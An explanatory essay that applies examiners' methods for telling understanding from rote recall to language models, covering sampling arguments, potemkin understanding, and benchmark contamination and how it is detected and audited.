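# Testing AI systems for understanding with the methods of teachers and examiners

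## What do examiners look for when they test understanding?

Examiners have long had to distinguish students who understand an idea from those who have memorised the words for it. Both may give the same correct answer to a direct question, so teachers also set unfamiliar problems, ask students to explain the idea in their own words, question them in conversation, or offer wrong answers that appeal to people with a particular false belief. Researchers now use these methods on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The methods were developed for human students, and how well they work on a program depends on why they work with people.

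The American physicist Richard Feynman, who taught for a time in Brazil, gave a well-known example of the examiner's problem. *The Problem of Teaching Physics in Latin America* (Feynman, 1963) describes advanced students who could instantly recite Brewster's law. Under this law, light that reflects off a material such as water at one particular angle is completely polarised, meaning that its waves all vibrate in a single direction. The tangent of that angle equals the material's refractive index, a measure of how strongly it bends light. Feynman pointed to the sunlight reflecting off the bay outside and asked what would happen if they looked at it through a piece of polaroid, a filter that passes only light vibrating in one direction, and turned the filter. None of them knew. When they tried it, they were delighted to see the reflections grow brighter and dimmer. Feynman compared the students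 to a book that lists Brewster's law in its index but has no entry for the sun on the bay.

This is one teacher's recollection, told to argue for reform, so it is weak evidence about Brazilian schools in general. But it clearly shows what examiners worry about.

### Understanding and rote recall

Understanding, in the examiner's sense, is the ability to use an idea correctly across the cases it covers, including cases the student has not rehearsed. Rote recall is repeating a memorized answer, definition or procedure without being able to use the idea elsewhere. Both definitions concern performance, so an examiner can apply them without a theory of what goes on in the student's head.

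The educational psychologist Mayer made the same distinction in *Rote Versus Meaningful Learning* (2002), using two imaginary students, Becky and Carla, who read the same textbook chapter on electrical circuits. Both can recall nearly all the important terms and facts. When asked to diagnose a fault in a circuit, Becky can't think of a solution, while Carla thinks of several. Mayer calls remembering the material "retention" and using it to solve a new problem "transfer". Good memory doesn't indicate a lack of understanding, since Carla remembers the chapter as well as Becky does, but a test of retention gives both students the same mark.

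A correct calculation, like a correct definition, may not show understanding, because people can learn procedures by rote too. The Carnegie Foundation's *The Assessment of “Understanding”* (2008), an essay by a teacher, describes a dissertation on whether advanced graduate students in mathematics and science education could explain the logic of long division. All of them could divide, but most could not say why the method works. In *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman*, Feynman (1997) describes a candidate in an oral entrance examination for an engineering school who defined diamagnetism perfectly and calculated how far a ray of light shifts sideways when it passes at an angle through a sheet of transparent material. Afterwards, Feynman asked for an example of a diamagnetic substance, and the candidate could not give one. Feynman then asked how an object on the table would appear through a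 tilted book made of glass. The candidate gave the rule for a mirror, despite having just done the calculation that answers the question.

### Four ways of asking

Examiners try to get past rehearsed answers, for example when they test Newton's third law. Under this law, when one body pushes or pulls on another, the second pushes or pulls on the first just as hard in the opposite direction. Many people can recite "for every action there is an equal and opposite reaction", so a pupil who writes it down gives little evidence of whether they understand the law.

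One remedy is to set an unfamiliar problem. A woman stands on a bathroom scale and presses down on the edge of the washbasin. Does the reading rise, fall or stay the same? It falls, because the basin pushes up on her as hard as she pushes down on it, so the scale supports less of her weight. The question doesn't mention Newton's third law, so the pupil has to notice that it applies before using it. A pupil who has already done this problem in class can skip that step.

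The examiner can also ask for an explanation in the pupil's own words, perhaps for a younger child. For example, the examiner might ask how a horse and cart can move if the cart pulls back on the horse exactly as hard as the horse pulls on the cart. A good answer considers the two bodies separately. The cart moves because the horse's pull on it is stronger than the friction holding it back. The horse moves because its hooves push backward on the ground, and the ground pushes it forward harder than the cart pulls it back. Many textbooks use this example, so a pupil could have memorised this explanation too, which is why it matters that the examiner asks for new words or a different audience.

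In a viva, the examiner questions the student aloud and chooses each question based on the last answer. Suppose a book lies on a table and the examiner asks which force is the third-law partner of the Earth's pull on the book. The student names the table's upward push, which is equal and opposite to that pull. The examiner then asks what the partner would be if the table were taken away. The Earth would still pull on the falling book, but the table would no longer push on it. A student with some grasp of the law can work out that the partner must be the book's pull on the Earth, and that it was the partner all along. If the first answer had been right, the examiner would have asked something else. This freedom to adapt the questions is the method's strength, though two examiners may not agree on the mark.

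A misconception probe uses wrong answers to detect misconceptions, which are wrong ideas that a person holds consistently and that therefore produce predictable mistakes. For example, a question might ask whether a lorry or a small car exerts the greater force on the other when they collide. The forces are equal, but someone who believes that heavier bodies push harder will choose the lorry. An examiner who knows of this belief includes "the lorry" as a distractor, a wrong option meant to attract people who hold it. Physics teachers have built a multiple-choice test, the Force Concept Inventory, around misconceptions like this one.

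According to the Carnegie Foundation essay, a student who understands a principle should also be able to explain it to a beginner, invent problems that illustrate it, find and correct a faulty use of it, and recognise it in problems that look different on the surface. For the last ability, the essay draws on an experiment in which Michelene Chi and colleagues asked physics novices and professors to sort textbook problems into groups. The novices tended to sort by visible features, such as whether a problem involved a pulley, while the professors sorted by the underlying physical law. By that standard, a pupil who understands Newton's third law would group a recoiling rifle with a swimmer pushing off from a wall.

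The list is based on a teacher's judgement, and its author does not say which tasks are harder than others. According to the essay, a student may understand a principle and still fail some of the tasks. A student who can do none of them almost certainly does not understand the principle, and one who does all of them flawlessly almost certainly does. Most students fall in between, and for them the examiner has to weigh one performance against another.

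### Ranking the questions

Examiners usually rank questions using Bloom's taxonomy. According to Krathwohl's *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy* (2002), Benjamin Bloom, an examiner at the University of Chicago, wanted universities to share questions so that they would have less work writing comprehensive examinations every year. To do this, they had to agree on how to describe what each question tested. In *Taxonomy of Educational Objectives* (1956), Bloom, Engelhart and colleagues asked what a student who "really understands" does that another student does not, and replaced the phrase with six levels ordered from simple to complex. A revision in 2001 renamed some levels and swapped the top two.

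| Level in the 2001 revision | Name in 1956 | A question on Newton's third law |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Knowledge | State the law. |
| Understand | Comprehension | Restate it without the words "action" and "reaction". |
| Apply | Application | Solve the bathroom-scale problem, with no hint that the law is relevant. |
| Analyse | Analysis | Find the hidden assumption in the argument that a horse cannot move a cart. |
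| Evaluate | Evaluation (then the top level) | Judge whether a classmate's experiment supports the law. |
| Create | Synthesis (then the fifth level) | Design a better experiment. |

Krathwohl reports that the original committee considered "understand" as a label but dropped it because teachers who wanted students to "really" understand could mean anything from comprehension to synthesis. The revisers brought it back as the name of the second level because teachers use it so often. Examiners use the word more broadly, to include higher levels as well, above all application. The revisers also dropped the rule that each level requires mastery of the one below. Explaining why something happens belongs to the second level and carrying out a familiar procedure to the third, but explaining can be harder, as the long-division students found.

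For an examiner, the important distinction is between questions that test application and those that don't. Bloom and colleagues count a question as application only if the situation is at least partly new to the student and nothing in it prompts the student to use a particular principle. A student who met the same situation while learning the principle only has to remember it. They note that one of their sample problems, about two people who share a job, would drop to comprehension if the class had already solved one just like it. The level of a question therefore depends partly on what the student has seen before.

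New questions are hard to find. Bloom and colleagues suggest three sources, each with a drawback. Invented situations can be so bizarre that students' answers are poor evidence of practical ability. Material from more advanced courses needs simplifying, and bright students may have read ahead and told their friends about it. A fresh angle on an everyday situation is probably best, but extremely difficult to devise.

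The taxonomy cites a study by Horrocks and Troyer that compared students' knowledge of facts with their ability to apply them. More than 100 students took one test of facts and principles about adolescent development and three tests that required them to apply those facts to case studies. The correlations between knowledge and application ranged from 0.31 to 0.54, after a correction for chance errors in the tests. (A correlation of 0 means that two scores have no linear relation, and 1 means that they have a perfect one.) Students who knew more tended to do better at applying what they knew, but neither score reliably predicted the other.

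A wrong answer is ambiguous too. The student may have misread the problem, picked the wrong principle, misapplied the right one or misinterpreted the result. Sometimes the student fails only because of how the question is worded. The taxonomy retells a story in which the philosopher John Dewey asked a class what they would find if they dug a hole in the earth. Nobody answered. Their teacher told Dewey that he had asked the wrong question, then asked the class for the state of the centre of the earth. They replied in unison, "Igneous fusion." The children had learned an answer but needed the exact cue to produce it.

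Test writers have hoped to learn how a student reasoned by wording each wrong option so that only one line of thought leads to it. Bloom and colleagues thought this works for few kinds of question, because students keep reaching answers, often the correct one, in ways no teacher foresaw. They preferred to have the student record the steps, or to have a few students solve the problem aloud while an observer took notes.

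### What a score supports

All of this rests on validity, the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from a test score. In *Validation of ELA and Mathematics Assessments*, the assessment researchers Herman and Choi (2012) say that evidence has to support each particular interpretation and use of the scores, and that this support comes in degrees. They reject the everyday habit of calling a test itself valid or invalid, as if validity were a fixed property.

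When a quiz asks pupils to write out Newton's third law, a full mark is good evidence that a pupil has learned the wording, but poor evidence that the pupil can reason about forces. A full mark on the bathroom-scale problem is better evidence of reasoning, but the same mark is weaker evidence if a teacher worked through the problem on the board the week before.

### From the viva to the benchmark

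The idea of examining a machine this way is older than language models. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. A Professor Jefferson had objected that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing replied that examiners already play a version of the game, questioning one player instead of two, in the viva voce, which they use "to discover whether some one really understands something or has 'learnt it parrot fashion.'"

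Turing then imagined a viva for a sonnet-writing machine. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and the machine answers that it would not scan. The examiner says that "a winter's day" would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. Each question depends on the previous answer, so the machine could not pass by playing a recording of someone reading a sonnet. Turing did not claim that such a performance would settle the mystery of consciousness, but he thought the question about machines could be answered without settling it.

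Most of the AI systems that researchers now test are language models, programs that take in text and continue it one word or piece of a word at a time. A language model contains adjustable numerical values, often many billions of them. During training, developers run huge quantities of text through the model, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the values so that the model gives a higher probability to whatever comes next in the text. Further training on sample answers, ratings of the model's own answers and problems with checkable solutions makes it good at responding to questions and instructions.

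A model's training data are all the material used to train it, including web pages, books and computer code. They usually include many textbook explanations and worked examination questions, so a model will have processed Newton's third law in thousands of wordings. Training changes the model's numerical values rather than storing the texts for it to look up, though a model can often reproduce well-known passages word for word. Some models can also search the web or run calculations while they answer, which turns a closed-book examination into an open-book one.

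A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A benchmark in mechanics might consist of 500 multiple-choice questions and an answer key, with the percentage of correct answers as the score. Because every model answers the same questions and a computer can mark them, testing is quick and the results are easy to compare. A score of 90 per cent would show that a model had answered 450 of those questions correctly. Whether we could also infer that it can handle the question about the woman at the washbasin depends, as it does for a pupil, on what the model had seen before.

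## Why can a short examination support a conclusion about a student?

An examination in mechanics might contain thirty questions, although the examiner could have set thousands. Teachers take a good mark as evidence that the student would have done well on the rest. They assume that the questions fairly sample the subject, that the student could not have memorised an answer to everything, and that people misunderstand a subject in only a few regular ways. These assumptions usually hold well enough for students that teachers seldom state them. Anyone who gives the same questions to a language model has to check each assumption.

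### Sampling the subject

*Understanding Understanding* (Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 2024) bases its definition of understanding on a fair sample. The definition applies to both people and machines, and it depends only on their answers. The examiner first sets the scope, which is the set of questions that a claim of understanding covers, together with the probability of drawing each one. "Arithmetic" is too vague to be a scope, since we expect more of a professional mathematician than of a fifteen-year-old. "Draw two numbers between 0 and 1,000,000 and one of the four operations" is precise enough, and it produces more questions than anyone could ask. The scope also includes natural rewordings of each question, so that a test-taker can't succeed by knowing only one wording.

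The examiner scores each answer from 0 to 1. To count as understanding the scope, a test-taker must reach a passing average across all of it, for example 0.7, and must almost never give a "ridiculous" answer, meaning one that scores 0. The second condition rules out someone who has a very high average but occasionally gives an answer that nobody who understood the subject would give. Ordinary mistakes and an occasional "I don't know" don't disqualify anyone. "I don't know" deserves little or no credit when the question is 1 + 1, but a high score when the question is whether P equals NP, a famous unsolved problem in computer science.

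Since nobody can ask every question in the scope, the examiner draws some at random and works out what the answers imply about the rest. Suppose a student answers n random questions without one ridiculous answer. If the student's true rate of ridiculous answers is p, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, the examiner looks for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

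(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded. For thirty questions the exact figure is 9.5 per cent, so a student with a perfect paper might still give a ridiculous answer to nearly one in ten of the questions the examiner left out.

Thirty questions are much better for estimating the average. The table gives figures from Leyton-Brown and Shoham's formulas for tests of different lengths, each at 95 per cent confidence.

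| Random questions asked | Lowest plausible true average, if the observed average is 0.9 | Highest plausible rate of ridiculous answers, if there were none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 26% |
| 30 | 0.72 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0.81 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.89 | 0.03% |

An exam of ordinary length can thus show that a student clears a passing grade of 0.7, but it shows very little about rare blunders, or ridiculous answers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest setting the limit on blunders so that a test-taker has a 95 per cent chance of answering 100 questions without one. That limit is about one blunder in 2,000 answers, and an examiner would need nearly 6,000 answers without a blunder to confirm that a test-taker meets it. If the test-taker makes three blunders, even 10,000 questions are too few.

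No school could set a test that long. A language model can easily answer 10,000 questions, but someone usually has to judge the answers, and at $10 each the marking would cost $100,000. The examiner would have to pay again whenever the developer retrained the model. In 2024 Leyton-Brown and Shoham judged that language models met both conditions only in narrow scopes, such as naming capital cities. They based this judgment on the absurd answers that models of the time gave, not on a trial of the full procedure, so the judgment is no guide to current models.

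Explanations can shorten the test. If a student shows a correct method for long multiplication, the examiner learns something about every multiplication problem, including those not on the test. Leyton-Brown and Shoham imagine a scope that is half multiplication and half literature. Once the examiner accepts the student's method for multiplication, all the remaining questions can be about literature, and each counts for as much as two to four questions drawn from the whole scope. This saving assumes that the test-taker really used the method they described and would apply it reliably every time. Leyton-Brown and Shoham admit that both assumptions are optimistic. A teacher who can see a student's working has some grounds for believing them, but the grounds are weaker with a language model. Leyton-Brown and Shoham give an example in which a model supported its answers with plausible but worthless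 explanations.

All these figures also depend on random sampling, and teachers don't sample at random. They choose questions they think are revealing and leave out those that seem too obvious to ask. Leyton-Brown and Shoham doubt that the omission matters much, because someone who lacked the obvious background knowledge would eventually get some of the harder questions wrong. That seems right for people, who generally learn the easy parts of a subject first, but it's less clear for a program that learned from textbooks and research papers together.

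### The limits of memory

A random sample shows how often a test-taker answers well, but not how they arrive at the answers. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold an hour's typed conversation using only stored replies. Its programmers first list every conversation two people could type in an hour in which one party's remarks all make sense. The list is extremely long but finite, because a typist can produce only so many strings of letters in an hour. When a judge types a sentence, the machine picks at random a conversation that begins with it and types the second line. After the judge replies, the machine picks a conversation that begins with those three lines and types the fourth, and so on. To give the machine a steady personality, the programmers might write its lines as one of their aunts, Bertha, would have answered.

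Every reply would be sensible, but Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". The intelligence its answers show is that of its programmers. Block compares it to someone who knows only English but has memorised replies in Chinese, and to a chess player who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He concludes that good answers alone cannot guarantee intelligence, because intelligence also depends on how the test-taker produces them.

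An examiner has to accept this as a point of logic. Examiners look for understanding by asking about unrehearsed cases, and there are none to ask Block's machine about, because its programmers have prepared for everything that could come up within the hour.

Nobody could build such a table in practice. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that it works in principle, but the resources it needs grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so each extra character about doubles the number of things someone might plausibly type. Stuart Shieber's *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) compares this growth with a deliberately generous estimate of how much information the universe could hold, 10^200 bits. The number of possible messages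 exceeds the number of bits when messages are about 670 characters long, or 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say. If the estimate were too low by a factor of 10^1000, messages of 800 words would still be long enough to exceed it.

A machine that relied on stored replies would therefore have no reply to most of what a judge could ask, and the judge could expose it by choosing questions at random. Shieber calculates that if the machine could respond sensibly to no more than half of all possible questions, its chance of handling at least 75 out of 100 random ones would be less than 1 in 500. He concludes only that a judge can rule out pure memorisation for all practical purposes. He doesn't claim that passing such a test proves intelligence, since another objection to the test might succeed.

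A student can learn the answers to a few hundred past questions, but not to every possible problem about forces. If the student solves several new ones, the most plausible explanation is that they have an ability that would let them solve many others. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended this kind of inference in *Can Machines Think?* (1985, reprinted 2004). His "quick-probe assumption" is that some short tests are so demanding that nothing could pass them without also being able to do many things the tester never checked. Dennett illustrates it with a test for great cities. If a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra and see a Rembrandt on a day picked at random, the city almost certainly has good libraries and restaurants too, because places that support an orchestra and a major museum tend to support much else. The inference fails if a small town learns what the test checks and hires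 an orchestra to pass it.

A short examination works only if the questioner can ask anything and the test-taker can't prepare for the particular questions. Shieber gives the example of a "cooked demo", in which someone shows off a program by keeping to a line of conversation the program was built to handle. The transcript impresses outsiders, who don't know that the questioner avoided everything else.

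A 1991 contest in Boston, billed as the first real Turing test, showed how much such restrictions matter. The organisers knew that no program of the day could pass as human under free questioning, so, as Shieber explains in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994), they gave each contestant a single topic and forbade the judges to use "trickery or guile". Ten judges talked to six programs and two people for about seven minutes each. The programs used crude devices, such as repeating the judge's sentence with "you" and "me" swapped, but five judges still classed the winning program as human. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", so its nonsense seemed to suit the topic. Three judges mistook a woman who talked about Shakespeare for a computer, at least one because they thought no human could know so much. Dennett, who headed the prize committee, had warned in 1985 that unspoken limits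 on the judges' questions lead people to overestimate machines drastically.

Shieber's arithmetic shows that a modern language model couldn't be a table of stored conversations. But the arithmetic only rules out a stored answer to every possible question. A model could still have stored answers to the thirty questions on a particular exam, especially if that exam has been on the internet for years. It may have read nearly every mechanics exam ever published, which a teacher can assume no student has done.

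### Few and regular misunderstandings

Even if the questions are new and the examiner draws them at random, the result applies only to questions of the same sort. A model that scores 95 per cent on a random sample of Advanced Placement questions, which American schools use to test university-level work, should score about 95 per cent on another such sample. We can't tell from the score whether it can use the same concepts outside an examination. Teachers do infer this about students from examination results, because they know roughly what mistakes people make. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning formally.

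A concept can be treated as a rule for sorting things into those that fit and those that don't. Let X be the set of all pieces of text relevant to the concept. An interpretation f is a function that gives each item in X a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it doesn't. The correct interpretation is f*. F_h is the set of all interpretations a human might hold, including f* and every human misunderstanding. A keystone set S is a smallest possible selection of items from X that separates f* from all of these misunderstandings, so a person whose interpretation agrees with f* on every item in S must hold f*.

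The haiku makes a good example. In the simple version that schools teach, a haiku is a poem of three lines with five, seven and five syllables. Mancoridis and colleagues imagine someone who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5. Let's add a person who thinks that any three-line poem is a haiku, and suppose that these are the only two mistakes people make. An examiner could then test for understanding with two poems:

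- **Poem A:** Rain taps on the roof / the cat sleeps beside the stove / and the kettle hums
- **Poem B:** Rain on the roof / the cat asleep / the kettle hums

Poem A is a haiku and Poem B, which has four syllables in every line, is not. The person who expects 5-8-5 wrongly rejects Poem A, and the person who accepts any three lines wrongly accepts Poem B. Only someone with the correct rule gets both right, and an examiner who dropped either poem would miss one of the mistakes. A and B therefore form a keystone set for people.

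Now imagine a test-taker with a rule that no human would come up with: a haiku has the pattern 5-7-5 and doesn't mention a colour. This test-taker accepts A and rejects B, which are the right answers. The mistake shows up only with a poem that mentions a colour:

- **Poem C:** Red leaves on the roof / the cat sleeps beside the stove / and the kettle hums

| Interpretation | Poem A | Poem B | Poem C |
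|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule, f* (5-7-5) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Human mistake: 5-8-5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Human mistake: any three lines | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Non-human mistake: 5-7-5 with no colour | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Mancoridis and colleagues write F_l for the set of interpretations a language model might have. If a model answers every question in a keystone set correctly but its interpretation isn't f*, they say the model has potemkin understanding, named after the sham villages in the Russian story. Each item the model then gets wrong, such as Poem C, is a potemkin.

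Short tests work for people because F_h is small. There are 2^20, or about a million, ways to sort twenty poems into haiku and non-haiku. If a student sorts ten of them correctly, there are still 2^10, or 1,024, ways to sort the other ten, and only one is correct. A teacher can ignore the other 1,023 because hardly any of them would occur to a person. A student who has the syllable count wrong, for example, will get it wrong in poem after poem, including the ten the teacher asked about.

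In their abstract and conclusion, Mancoridis and colleagues state that human tests are valid for models *only* if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. They formally prove a more modest claim, that keystone sets are valid for models *if* F_l equals F_h. The proof is easy. If F_l equals F_h, any interpretation a model has is one a human could also have, so if it agrees with f* on all of S, it must be f* by the definition of a keystone set.

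The converse is false, as the haiku shows. Suppose models sometimes make the 5-8-5 mistake but never think that any three lines make a haiku. F_l is then smaller than F_h, but every model that has the rule wrong still fails on Poem A or Poem B. Or suppose some models think a haiku must mention an animal in its first line. No human thinks this, so the two sets differ, but these models would reject Poem A and fail the test. The two sets therefore need not be equal. The test works if every wrong interpretation in F_l disagrees with f* on at least one item in S, even if some of those interpretations are ones no human would hold.

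The difficulty of meeting this condition depends on what F_l includes. Mancoridis and colleagues define it as the interpretations available to any possible language model. Taken literally, that could include almost any way of sorting the poems, and then no test shorter than the full list would be safe. This is Block's problem again, since a test that must guard against every conceivable machine has to include every question. An examiner testing a particular model only has to consider the mistakes that model might make, which must be found by experiment. Experiments are also needed to check for what psychologists call measurement invariance, a broader property that holds when a test relates to an ability in the same way in two groups.

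One potemkin is enough to show that a keystone set fails for a model. The examiner can repair the set by adding Poem C, but the model may follow another odd rule, perhaps about poems that mention numbers. Teachers have learned from experience roughly when they can stop adding questions for people.

The framework also assumes that a test-taker has one settled interpretation. This assumption fits a person who firmly believes in 5-8-5. But a model may write a poem as an example of a haiku and then, in a new conversation, classify the same poem as not a haiku. No single function f describes such a model, and its answer to Poem A today may not predict its answer tomorrow. Mancoridis and colleagues found some such inconsistency in every model they checked.

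### Students who only know the definition

In their main experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues use a single keystone question, which asks the model to define a concept. They reason that anyone who can clearly define a haiku understands what a haiku is. They then test whether the model can use the concept. In all seven models they tested, they found potemkins, which are cases where a model defines a concept correctly but fails to use it correctly.

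Teachers will object that students memorise definitions too, as Feynman's candidate did with diamagnetism. Other students get by with rules of their own, as a pupil known as Benny did in mathematics. If people can define a concept without understanding it, a definition is not a keystone even for people. A model that defines a concept but fails to use it may be doing what many students do.

Mancoridis and colleagues partly accept this. They agree that we might not trust a student who can state the quadratic formula until we have seen the student apply it a few times. In a further analysis, they therefore counted a model as passing the keystone only if it defined the concept and also classified several examples correctly. They then checked whether it got ten more examples right. The longer keystone improved the results only modestly, which suggests that the problem goes beyond a poor choice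 of first question. However, ten out of ten is a strict standard, which a test-taker who classified 95 per cent of examples correctly would meet only about 60 per cent of the time.

Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the same tests to a group of students. They looked through the models' mistakes and judged that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make them. That may well be true, but the relevant comparison is with people who can recite the definitions without understanding them. Without knowing how often those people fail, we can't tell how much of the gap between defining a concept and using it is peculiar to models and how much is ordinary rote recall.

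The objection shows that a definition is a bad choice for a keystone set, which examiners already knew, but it doesn't undermine the logic of keystone sets. A teacher who suspects that a pupil has memorised the definition of a haiku can ask for a new haiku about the school bus, and then show the pupil Poems A and B. If the pupil gets these right, the teacher can stop, because no pupil has a secret rule about colours. An examiner who got the same answers from a model would still have to try Poem C, because the model might have such a rule.

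## What happens when the model has already seen the questions?

A short examination loses much of its value once teachers know roughly what will be on it. American schools had this problem in the 1980s, when many states and districts began to judge teachers and schools by test results. Scores rose within a few years, and by 1988 a physician, John Cannell, was complaining that almost every state reported scores above the national average.

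### Audit tests in schools

Daniel Koretz, then at the RAND Corporation, checked such gains by giving pupils an audit test, a second test that nobody had prepared them for. In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) tried this in a large, poor urban district that took part on condition of anonymity. Until 1986 the district had used a commercial test that the paper calls Test C. It then switched to another, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave third-graders the old Test C.

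The tests report scores as grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is what the median American pupil gets in the seventh month of third grade, and each tenth of a point is a month of schooling. In mathematics, the district's median school scored 4.25 in the last year of Test C, fell to 3.7 on the new test, Test B, and was back up to 4.3 by 1990. About 750 pupils took both tests that year. Their median mathematics score was 4.5 on Test B, at the 67th percentile nationally, but only 3.8 on Test C, at the 51st. Seven months of apparent learning did not show up on Test C, which the district had been using four years earlier. In reading, the median score was 3.4 on both tests.

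An audit test can mislead if it is harder than the familiar one, or if pupils don't try because the result doesn't count. To adjust for difficulty, Koretz and colleagues wrote another test with the same content as Test B but different kinds of question, and calibrated it against Test B in two other districts that didn't use Test B for high-stakes testing. After this adjustment, pupils still scored seven months lower in mathematics and three months lower in reading. To check motivation, the researchers gave some pupils a parallel form of Test B, with new questions written to the same plan. These scores came within a month of the official ones, so the pupils were evidently trying.

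If pupils had memorised particular questions, their scores should have fallen on the parallel form, which used new ones. They didn't, although the extra practice might have hidden a small drop. Koretz and colleagues concluded that teachers were concentrating on material specific to Test B. An audit that copies the old test too closely can therefore miss score inflation.

RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* counts the 1991 study among a growing body of evidence that high stakes narrow teaching and distort scores. But Phelps (2017), in *The “Teaching to the Test” Family of Fallacies*, calls it a fallacy that high stakes inflate scores by causing teaching to the test. The 1991 study compared different tests within one district and did not compare districts with higher and lower stakes, so it is better evidence that the mathematics scores were inflated than that the stakes inflated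 them.

### Copies, rewordings and practice

A test can end up in a language model's training data through web pages, public datasets or practice material, even if the developers never intended to teach to the test. Researchers call this contamination. Suppose a benchmark includes this question: "A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30. How many are left?" The training data might help a model answer it in several ways.

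| What the training data contain | Example |
|---|---|
| An exact copy | The question as written, with the answer, 18 |
| A paraphrase | "Thirty rolls have gone from a batch of four dozen. What remains?" |
| A translation | "Un panadero llena 4 bandejas con 12 panecillos cada una y vende 30. ¿Cuántos quedan?" |
| Practice on the type | Thousands of other problems in which one multiplies two numbers and subtracts a third |

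Exact copies of test questions turn up even in carefully filtered training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3. They found exact copies of at least 49.5 per cent of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since removed these copies. The researchers also looked for "semantic duplicates", differently worded items from which a model could learn to solve the test question. Every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, had at least one, as did 76 per cent of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site.

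The overlap in these figures can arise without anyone copying the tests, because MBPP asks for standard routines that programmers write all the time, such as flattening a list that contains other lists. Benchmark authors add to the overlap by reusing questions. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 38.2 per cent took questions from earlier benchmarks or human examinations.

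Practising the same type of question is the hardest case to judge. A pupil who does a hundred problems about rolls and trays is learning arithmetic in the normal way, and we wouldn't call it cheating. The practice becomes a problem when it raises the score without improving the pupil's ability outside the test.

### Looking for traces

A developer can search the training data for text that overlaps with a benchmark. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, describes a typical procedure. The developers cut each benchmark question into runs of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) and store the runs in an index. A program then searches every training document for these runs. When it finds one, such as "fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and", it extends the match token by token and scores the document by how much of the question, answer and any accompanying passage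 the document contains. The developers delete documents that score 0.85 or more.

The paraphrase about four dozen rolls shares no such run with the original, so the program would miss it. The K2-Horizon developers admit that their search misses paraphrases and translations, and *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a report on translated training data, notes that translated questions can still inflate scores. Spiesberger and colleagues confirmed a set of duplicates and then ran several developers' published filters on them. The best single filter removed 6.5 per cent of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together removed about 11 per cent of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6 per cent of the MBPP ones.

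Some developers also remove the suspect questions from the benchmark and score the model again. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on a family of small models, searched for similar meanings as well as shared text, and found that most scores changed by less than 2.5 points. This is mildly reassuring, but any leaked question the search missed is still in the "clean" version. Outsiders usually can't do any of this, because few companies publish their training data.

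An outsider can give the model the first half of a test question and see whether it supplies the second half word for word. But the first half narrows down the rest, so a model that has never seen the question may still guess well. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a stricter check on base models, which have completed only the first stage of training, where they learn to continue text. The researchers showed each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out the next questions in the test, in order, with the correct answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the question, the options and the reference answer all matched.

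By this measure, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 per cent of HumanEval, a set of Python problems, and 80 per cent of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9 per cent of HumanEval and 1 per cent of GSM8K. In one case ERNIE copied a misspelling, "examble", from the original. A model is very unlikely to do this unless it has trained on the text.

Even this check can give false alarms. The benchmark WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model given one sentence can write the other without having seen it before. All four models in the study "reproduced" 13 to 14 per cent of WinoGrande, including two that reproduced very little else. A lack of matches doesn't prove that a model hasn't seen the questions either, since a different prompt might get it to reproduce them.

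A third method uses the probabilities that a model assigns to text. A tester feeds in a benchmark question and records how probable the model found each token, given the tokens before it. The average, per character, is

(1/c) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where xᵢ is the i-th token and c is the number of characters. Values closer to zero mean that the model found the text more predictable. If the original wording scores much closer to zero than equally natural rewordings do, the model has probably trained on it. But simple, formulaic questions are predictable anyway, and the published wording may just be the most natural one. The method also requires access to the probabilities, which companies don't always give.

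### Auditing the models

The methods above check whether a model has seen the questions, while an audit test measures how much that exposure affects its score. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a parallel test to GSM8K. Human writers produced 2,108 problems without help from any language model, and 1,205 passed the checks. The researchers matched the new problems to the old ones in the number of steps and the size of the answers.

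They also used people to check how well the new problems matched the old ones. Nineteen annotators tried to pick out the one new problem in a group of five and succeeded 21.8 per cent of the time, barely better than the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems in fifteen minutes and 4.36 new ones. The new test was therefore about as hard as the old one, or slightly easier.

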